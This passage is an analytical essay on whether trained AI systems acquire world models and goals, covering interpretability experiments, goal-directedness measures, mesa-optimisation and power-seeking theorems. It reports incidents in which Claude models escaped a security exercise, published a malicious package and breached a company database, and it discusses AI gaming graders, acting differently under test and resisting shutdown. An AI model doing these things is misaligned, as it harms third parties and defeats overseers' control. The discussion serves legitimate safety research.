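The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues tests for a deeper kind of model. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Someone who had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits should need few examples for this, but the network's predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for a formula that would fit these predictions, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended on the mass of a single body and did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

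The network's design may have been partly responsible. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and did so poorly. They gave new networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Networks given a long stretch of past positions fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, and extended it, while those given only the most recent positions represented forces, as Newton did.

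Both methods can predict the same orbits, so accurate predictions don't show which one a network uses. The original orbit network is therefore a counterexample to the loose idea that a network must learn the mechanism behind whatever it predicts well. It doesn't contradict the recovery theorem, because that theorem concerns agents that act and recovers only how one state leads to the next, which isn't enough to distinguish the two methods.

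### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without an explicit model of the game or a search procedure. Its network does three rounds of computation before each move.

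The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before it moved.

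Bush and colleagues tested whether these routes guided the agent. They designed levels with a short and a long path to the solution, then changed the agent's activations to encode the long path. They used random vectors of similar size as a control.

| Change made in the last layer | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
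| Agent pushes a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success varied widely between sets, but the difference is still large. The agent's behaviour depends on its representation of what it will do later.

Bush and colleagues count this as planning only if the agent also evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence for that is less direct, consisting largely of examples in which the agent starts to form a route, abandons it because it is blocked, and forms a longer one. A simpler process might produce the same pattern, such as one that spreads arrows from square to square by local rules until they connect a box to a target. The network is well suited to such a process because it has a group of units for each square and passes information between neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design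 and in another game, but they leave open whether generic agents learn to plan in generic environments.

Even on the favourable reading, the agent plans toward goals that the puzzle supplies. The targets are visible on the board, and the agent has only ever had to fill them. The experiment supports the claim that training can produce a search process, but it does not show that the agent has a stored goal it would carry into a different setting.

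### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, so rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether they plan. A writer who begins the second line of a couplet with no ending in mind may find that no suitable rhyme fits. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used linear probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, the coming rhyme could be read from the activations at the end of the first line, and more easily in larger models.

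They then used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a run on a different input. If a model has settled on a rhyme by the end of the first line, patching that position should change how the second line ends. This happened only in Gemma-3-27B, where five attention heads (parts that move information between positions) accounted for about 90% of the effect. In every other model the effect was close to zero, because the model kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line. The probes alone would have made all of these models seem to plan, though their success is less surprising given that the end of the line comes straight after the word that sets the rhyme.

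*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It tests for both an early representation of the rhyme and words in the middle of the line that lead up to it. Those words are harder to explain as copying. The disagreement may come partly from the method. Steering adds a chosen signal to the activations, possibly a stronger one than the network would produce, whereas patching uses activations the network has produced. In either case, preparing for a word a few tokens ahead is much more limited than choosing actions by their predicted effect on the world.

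### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

To measure goal-directedness, researchers first have to say which goal they mean. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It puts a number on behavioural goal-directedness by comparing predictions that assume the goal with random guesses. For a single choice among *n* actions with utilities *U*(*a*), the prediction is

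*p*(*a*) ∝ exp(β*U*(*a*))

where β sets how strongly the agent favours better outcomes, and we pick the β that predicts best. The measure is then the average of log₂ *p*(*a*) over the agent's actual choices, plus log₂ *n*.

Suppose a mouse must turn left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching it. A mouse that turns towards it 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time and scores 0 for that goal, but it scores 1 bit for the goal of being on the left.

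With this measure, researchers can avoid Shah's construction, in which any policy maximises some utility function, by restricting the utility to variables such as the mouse's location and excluding its actions. The score is also zero for anything the agent can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in small experiments. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggest a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that each reward only a few situations. They also tested it in toy environments.

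*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) distinguishes a lack of effort from a lack of ability in language models. It measures the abilities a task needs separately, works out how well a model that used them fully would do, and compares this with the model's actual performance. A model that can measure objects accurately when asked, but measures them carelessly as part of a longer job, gets a low score. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell short of full goal-directedness. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The models tested date from early 2025, and later ones are much better at long tasks.

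Arghal and colleagues found that useless keys sometimes distracted the agent they tested, but its pursuit of its goal was robust to grid changes that preserved the task's difficulty.

These tests all measure how well a language model pursues a goal that someone has given it. A model with no goal of its own could get a perfect score, just as an agent with no goal of its own could have low regret on every request in the recovery theorem.

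### Persistence in the 2026 security incidents

Recent agents can pursue an assigned goal for many hours. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Their task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

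In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address. Getting an email address seemed to require a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service and published the package. A company installed the package and leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. A behavioural measure would presumably give this a high score for goal-directedness, because each step makes sense as a means to the next.

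Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. An agent might behave like this because it values flags for their own sake, because it carries out whatever instruction it has, or because it tends to continue whatever it has been doing.

Some of the evidence counts against an overriding desire for the flag. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it eight times, but the command didn't work. When the researchers replayed another incident and gave the model a way to end the task, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. But they had promised not to penalise the model for this, so the result is also consistent with a model that cares about its score.

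There is also evidence of simple momentum. The researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to leave other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Its persistence therefore depended partly on its own recent activity, which we would not expect if a fixed goal alone were driving it.

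The model's written reasoning doesn't settle what it believed. Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, but later said that it should not have inferred beliefs from what the models had written. At one point in the replayed Mythos 5 incident, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the attack stayed at about 45%. As with the rhyme probes, the researchers could read information from the model that its behaviour did not depend on. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was real stopped the attack by the original route.

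To find out whether a goal is the system's own, researchers would need to test whether the same internal representation still directs its actions when its task changes. They could remove the task or assign one that conflicts with the suspected goal.

### How the theorems' predictions have fared

None of these experiments measures regret on the full set of goals that a theorem requires, so they test the theorems' predictions only loosely. They best support the prediction that varied demands make a network store more information about its environment. The contrast between the two taxi networks is strong evidence for it, and the belief states found by Shai and colleagues are close to what we would expect from Wentworth's theorem.

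A network can perform well on one task without a full world model. The shortest-route network had a weak map, and the orbit network did not apply Newton's laws. This is consistent with the theorems, since each relies on varied goals, changed environments or some other demand that a single task may not make. Minimal memory also describes real networks poorly, since the recurrent networks discussed earlier kept irrelevant information.

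None of these studies applied the recovery algorithm to a capable agent that learned without a built-in model. Richens and colleagues used agents that had one. A language model agent in a simulated world would be a natural subject, because it can take long composite goals as instructions and the researchers would know the true transition function. The Sokoban agent shows that training can produce something like a planner, but no theorem yet specifies when training must produce one. There is no precise prediction to test for step 4, because in almost all of these experiments the researchers or the training task supplied the goal.

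## What AI risk arguments take from the theorems

Arguments that advanced AI will endanger people usually rely on two steps of the argument from good performance to goals: that the system has a goal of its own (step 4), and that this goal is broad, lasting and in conflict with ours (step 5). Some authors cite a theorem to support these steps. Others argue only from what training rewards, so their arguments could be sound even if none of the theorems applied to real systems.

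### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give an influential argument from training in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, which is close to structural goal-directedness. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters, and it may produce a network that is also an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimiser*. The programmers choose the reward but not the mesa-optimiser's objective, which only has to lead to high scores on the training tasks.

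Their main reason to expect mesa-optimisers is that varied tasks favour search. They measure search in bits, with one bit for each halving of the remaining options. Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total, and the network meets *N* kinds of situation that each require a completely different policy. If the network supplies *x* bits itself by searching once it knows its situation, and building that ability uses up *f*(*x*) bits of training, each situation receives

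(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits. Say that *P* is 1,000 and that each bit of search costs 20 bits of training, so *x* can be at most 50.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with the most search possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

Preparing every response in advance works better for training when there are few kinds of situation, and building a search works better when there are many. Similarly, a map was better than a routing table once the warehouse robot had enough destinations. Hubinger and colleagues call this account of training a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

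Their other main reason is compression, since a search program can be shorter than a list of responses. Selection for short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver, even if training included only one maze.

They also describe pressures against search, such as penalties on computing time and the difficulty of reaching a complex algorithm through small improvements.

This argument covers steps 3 and 4, and it is more convincing about search than about goals. The Sokoban agent suggests that training can produce something like a search, but the objective of a search can come from the input. For example, a warehouse robot could receive a new destination with each order, search its map for a route, and delete the destination on arrival. It would be an optimiser while it searched but would have no objective between orders. The toy model counts bits of search and does not specify where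 the objective comes from. The argument works better for a network trained on one fixed reward without instructions, because any search it does needs a built-in objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an objective will be coherent, and they write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Training for success and training for scores

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as though it wants things. Hard tasks contain obstacles, and a system that keeps trying to get around them succeeds more often than one that gives up. Training therefore strengthens whatever makes the system persist. They expect the resulting preferences to differ from what the developers intended, much as human tastes differ from what evolution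 selected for. Yudkowsky has also defended coherence arguments, but their argument here goes from step 1 to step 5 without using them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives a good reason to expect behavioural goal-directedness. But a persistent network could be one that works tenaciously on whatever task it has and stops when the task ends, or one that has a lasting aim of its own and completes tasks because doing so currently serves that aim. If both do the tasks equally well, the training score can't distinguish them. The argument therefore needs a further claim about which kind of network training is more likely to produce. Human evolution is a precedent for the second kind, but it is a single case and worked very differently from gradient descent.

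Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave a similar warning in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and nobody can stop them. According to *Sock puppets* (Field 2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He thinks better graders and fixes for such cheating should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

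Christiano's argument is about what companies reward and how models respond, so experiments can test its premises, and a flaw in the good regulator theorem would not affect it. If models stopped gaming their graders as they became more capable, the argument would be much weaker.

### A utility function read into Wentworth's theorem

Some readers have drawn a conclusion about goals directly from a theorem. One reviewer of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* took Wentworth's result to imply that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments for something resembling expected-utility maximisation. The reviewer found it amazing that such conclusions were provable, or at least under plausible conditions, and invited objections.

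The claim that capable systems have world models is a reasonable extrapolation, provided that the tasks vary enough and memory is scarce. The claim that they have goals repeats one of the theorem's assumptions, which is that the regulator maximises the expected value of a score chosen by the person applying the theorem. The theorem adds only that this maximiser has a memory.

*Agent*, a web page by researchers who want to prove theorems about agent structure, gives a more careful version of the inference. They consider a system that reliably pushes the world towards some outcomes in a wide variety of environments. Any fixed sequence of actions that helps in one environment could do harm in another. The system must therefore use its observations to work out which environment it is in, they argue, so it must have some kind of model. This is an informal argument for steps 2 and 3, but it does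 not establish that the system represents values, which the researchers list as a separate part of an agent.

### Two doors and four end states

The power-seeking theorems come closest to supporting step 5. They formalize *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or gathering resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the first of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

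Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to one end state, and the right door leads to a choice of three. The agent stays permanently in the end state it reaches, and only the reward there matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are behind the right door, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions.

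The rewards don't have to be random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the end states. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues mean this kind of count when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

Here the *power* of a state means, roughly, how well an agent can do from there on average over many reward functions. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the state behind the left door has a power of 1/2. The state behind the right door has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the best of three draws. So going right is power-seeking, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

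Being switched off resembles the left door, because it usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave. If there were 1,000 other places to end up, shutdown would be best for only one in 1,001 assignments of rewards. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward would generally stop people from switching them off, if they physically could.

This calculation assumes step 4. It starts with an agent that has a reward function and a policy that maximises it, so it can't be evidence that trained networks have goals. It also relies on an assumption about how goals are distributed. If a developer puts the highest reward behind the left door, an optimal agent goes left every time, even though 3/4 of reward functions favour the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually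 try to specify a good one. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing some setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. In one of their examples, the setting has six possible values, and the decision-maker chooses outcome A at one of them and outcome B at the other five, without maximising anything. A decision-maker that chooses A at every value is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the idea to agents that learn, and warns that highly retargetable training procedures may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

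The second theorem covers many more systems, but its conclusion is weaker. A procedure that chooses at random also counts as retargetable, so "tends to seek power" can mean only that most settings lead to the larger set of outcomes. The theorem also still depends on an assumption about distribution, now over settings instead of rewards. For a trained network, the settings would include the data and reward, which developers don't choose at random.

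### Critics and replies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants both assumptions for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose.

In a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to suit Sia better, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, there is a mild bias towards those that leave less to chance. If one act has a certain outcome, another has two equally likely outcomes and a third has four, their chances of being Sia's best choice are about 38%, 33% and 29%. This is because averaging over several outcomes tends to give a middling value, so an act with a single outcome is more likely to be the best or the worst. The bias doesn't particularly favour survival or self-improvement. Gallow suggests that Sia might leave more to chance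 by making herself cleverer, since she can't foresee what she would then choose.

Gallow also finds that Sia tends to preserve her present desires and to make choices that leave her more choices later. The second bias matches the example of the doors, although Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having power in any ordinary sense. He also objects that power-seeking arguments often confuse what would be useful to have with what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

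Gallow also objects that, in Turner and colleagues' model, an end state has the same reward however the agent reached it. Gallow thinks a real agent may care about what it does along the way too. If Sia most wants to calculate the digits of π, she may not want to interrupt her calculations to take over the world's computers.

One reply to Gallow is that his random draw is unrealistic, because it treats Sia's liking for one possible world as independent of her liking for every other. Real agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants many digits of π probably likes all the worlds that contain many digits, and more computers would make most of those worlds easier to reach. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow asked critics which distribution of desires they would use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could find for an argument in which intelligence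 and desires are unrelated. Both sides have a point, and the conclusion depends heavily on which distribution is used.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) considers the wider argument that AI will disempower humanity by seeking power. He thinks this argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic. Using his own formal framework, he concludes that the claim of instrumental convergence contains at least an element of truth but may not help much with prediction.

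Turner has also become critical of one way of applying such results. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, helped extend the theorems to trained agents by assuming that a network's policy is optimal for some reward function compatible with its training. Turner objected that people can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, so the assumption is a poor guide to what a network will do in new situations. He also doubted that the maze-solving networks he had studied represent a reward function internally. Defenders of the extension replied that the policy only has to be optimal for some suitable function, whether or not the network represents that function internally, but this doesn't address Turner's first objection.

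### How broad and lasting a goal would be

Even if we grant that a system has a goal, step 5 requires a particular kind of goal, and the theorems do not determine which kind the system has. A utility function that counts only the orders shipped before midnight satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does one that covers the next thousand years. In the recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues, the investigator decides how long each goal is.

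The power-seeking theorems assume, rather than derive, that agents care about the long-term future. Turner and colleagues' conclusion about shutdown applies to agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about its next state compares the reward just behind the left door with the reward just behind the right one, so the number of end states beyond each door doesn't matter. If both rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution, each door is best half the time, and the 3/4 becomes 1/2.

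Seeking power can also interfere with a narrow goal. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would just delay the milk. The argument may not apply to an agent that wants to be *certain* of delivering the milk, since it might take many precautions. But that is a different goal, and someone would have to explain why training had produced it.

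The final part of step 5 is conflict with humans. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. Their example has only one agent, so no one loses anything when it moves right. Conflict is more likely when the agent needs something that people also need, such as control of its off switch.

### A predictor without goals

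If world models and goals are separate, developers could try to build a system that has a world model but no goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain data and another would use them to answer questions, both with explicit probabilities. The system would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. People could use it for research, or to estimate the risk of harm from another AI's proposed action and block the action if the risk is too high.

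The theorems do not rule out a system that models the world without having goals about it. The recovery theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent has the information in a world model, but not that any system with this information is such an agent. For example, a weather service can predict storms without having a goal for where they go.

The usual reply is that such a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the environment. Suppose a predictor can estimate how many parcels will leave on time under any schedule for the warehouse robots. A short program could run the predictor on 50 schedules, send the robots the one with the highest estimate, and repeat every hour. The predictor would still have no goal, but together with the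 program it would behave like an agent with the goal of getting parcels out on time.

This reply is correct, so a predictor is safe only if the people who have it can't or won't build such a program. The reply also counts against the idea that goals arrive automatically with a world model, since somebody had to write the program and choose what it maximised. The program isn't always short. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps there are 10²⁰ plans, so a program that looks far ahead needs a good way to choose which plans to test with the predictor.

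Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way a predictor might come to have goals. People often act as optimisers, so predicting them may require reasoning about optimisation. A system that does this might reuse the same machinery to optimise for goals of its own, or might have to run something like human judgement, including its motives. This is speculative, but it applies directly to language models, whose training consists largely of predicting what people have written. Hubinger and colleagues think the risk is lower for tasks that don't involve people. They also suggest restricting each system to a narrow task and combining many such systems to get the abilities of a general one.

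### How much the risk argument needs

A defender of the risk argument can accept most of these criticisms, because the argument doesn't need certainty. Someone who gave each of the five steps a 70% chance, assuming the steps before it held, would give the whole argument about a 17% chance, which is alarming for a catastrophe. Proving step 2 would raise that only to 24%, so the theorems matter less to this version of the argument than people on either side might think.

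Developers also train for autonomy on purpose. A company that sells an AI agent wants it to work on a task for hours or days, recover from mistakes and get round obstacles. Because developers are deliberately selecting for this behaviour, no theorem is needed to show that selection favours it. Such agents are therefore very likely to behave in a goal-directed way, at least towards the tasks they receive. Whether the goal is the system's own remains open, but a developer can also directly give a system a broad and lasting goal, such as keeping a business profitable.

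A system may also be able to cause serious harm if it only behaves as though it has a goal, without representing one internally. When Claude Mythos 5 entered a real company's database during a security exercise, the intrusion was the same for the company whether the model represented a goal or merely tended to continue what it was doing. A system that reliably gets round whatever blocks its task is dangerous if a safety measure is what blocks it.

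A system's internal structure matters more for predicting what it will do next. *Behavior versus structure*, a companion page to *Agent*, argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas an agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour more generally. A takeover would require a system to pursue the same end competently across many situations that were not in its training. Ordinary persistence at assigned tasks is therefore good evidence of the risk of accidents like the one with Mythos 5, but weaker evidence of the risk of a takeover. This difference shrinks as developers train on longer and more varied tasks, because fewer situations are entirely new and, if Hubinger and colleagues are right, search becomes a better solution.

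### Auditing an agent's world model

The recovery theorem may also help make AI safer. Several proposals for safe AI require an accurate model of the agent's environment, so that people can check a plan before the agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues note that agents may become capable in environments that people can't yet model, but their theorem shows that an investigator can extract a model from the agent itself. The model's guaranteed accuracy also increases with the agent's competence at long goals, where the researchers expect problems such as gaming the reward to matter most.

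Suppose the warehouse network outputs a plan to close aisle 4 for an hour. An auditor could run the plan on the extracted model and find a 20% chance that parcels will pile up in front of a fire exit. This information may have been in the network all along without affecting the plan, because the network's score depended only on deliveries. The auditor could also look for mistakes, such as a transition that has zero probability in the model but happens every week according to her records.

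In principle, a world model extracted from a network could help a researcher find out whether the network has goals of its own. She would first recover the model from the network's choices on goals she had assigned. Then she would leave the network without a task, observe what it did and use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what it was trying to achieve. Richens and colleagues note that this method can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments, so she would have to repeat the observation under different conditions.

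The main practical obstacle is the size of the environment. Even the small test environment of Richens and colleagues had as many as 500 transitions, so an audit with 100 questions per transition would take 50,000 questions. A warehouse where each of ten robots can be in any of 1,000 places has 10³⁰ arrangements of the robots alone. Richens and colleagues leave scalable algorithms to future work.

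The method also assumes that the agent's choices reflect its actual estimates. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. A network could mislead the auditor by choosing as though robots got through an aisle half the time when the true figure was 30%. Its regret on those questions would be high, but, as with Lu and colleagues' check, she could detect this only if she already knew the transition's true probability.
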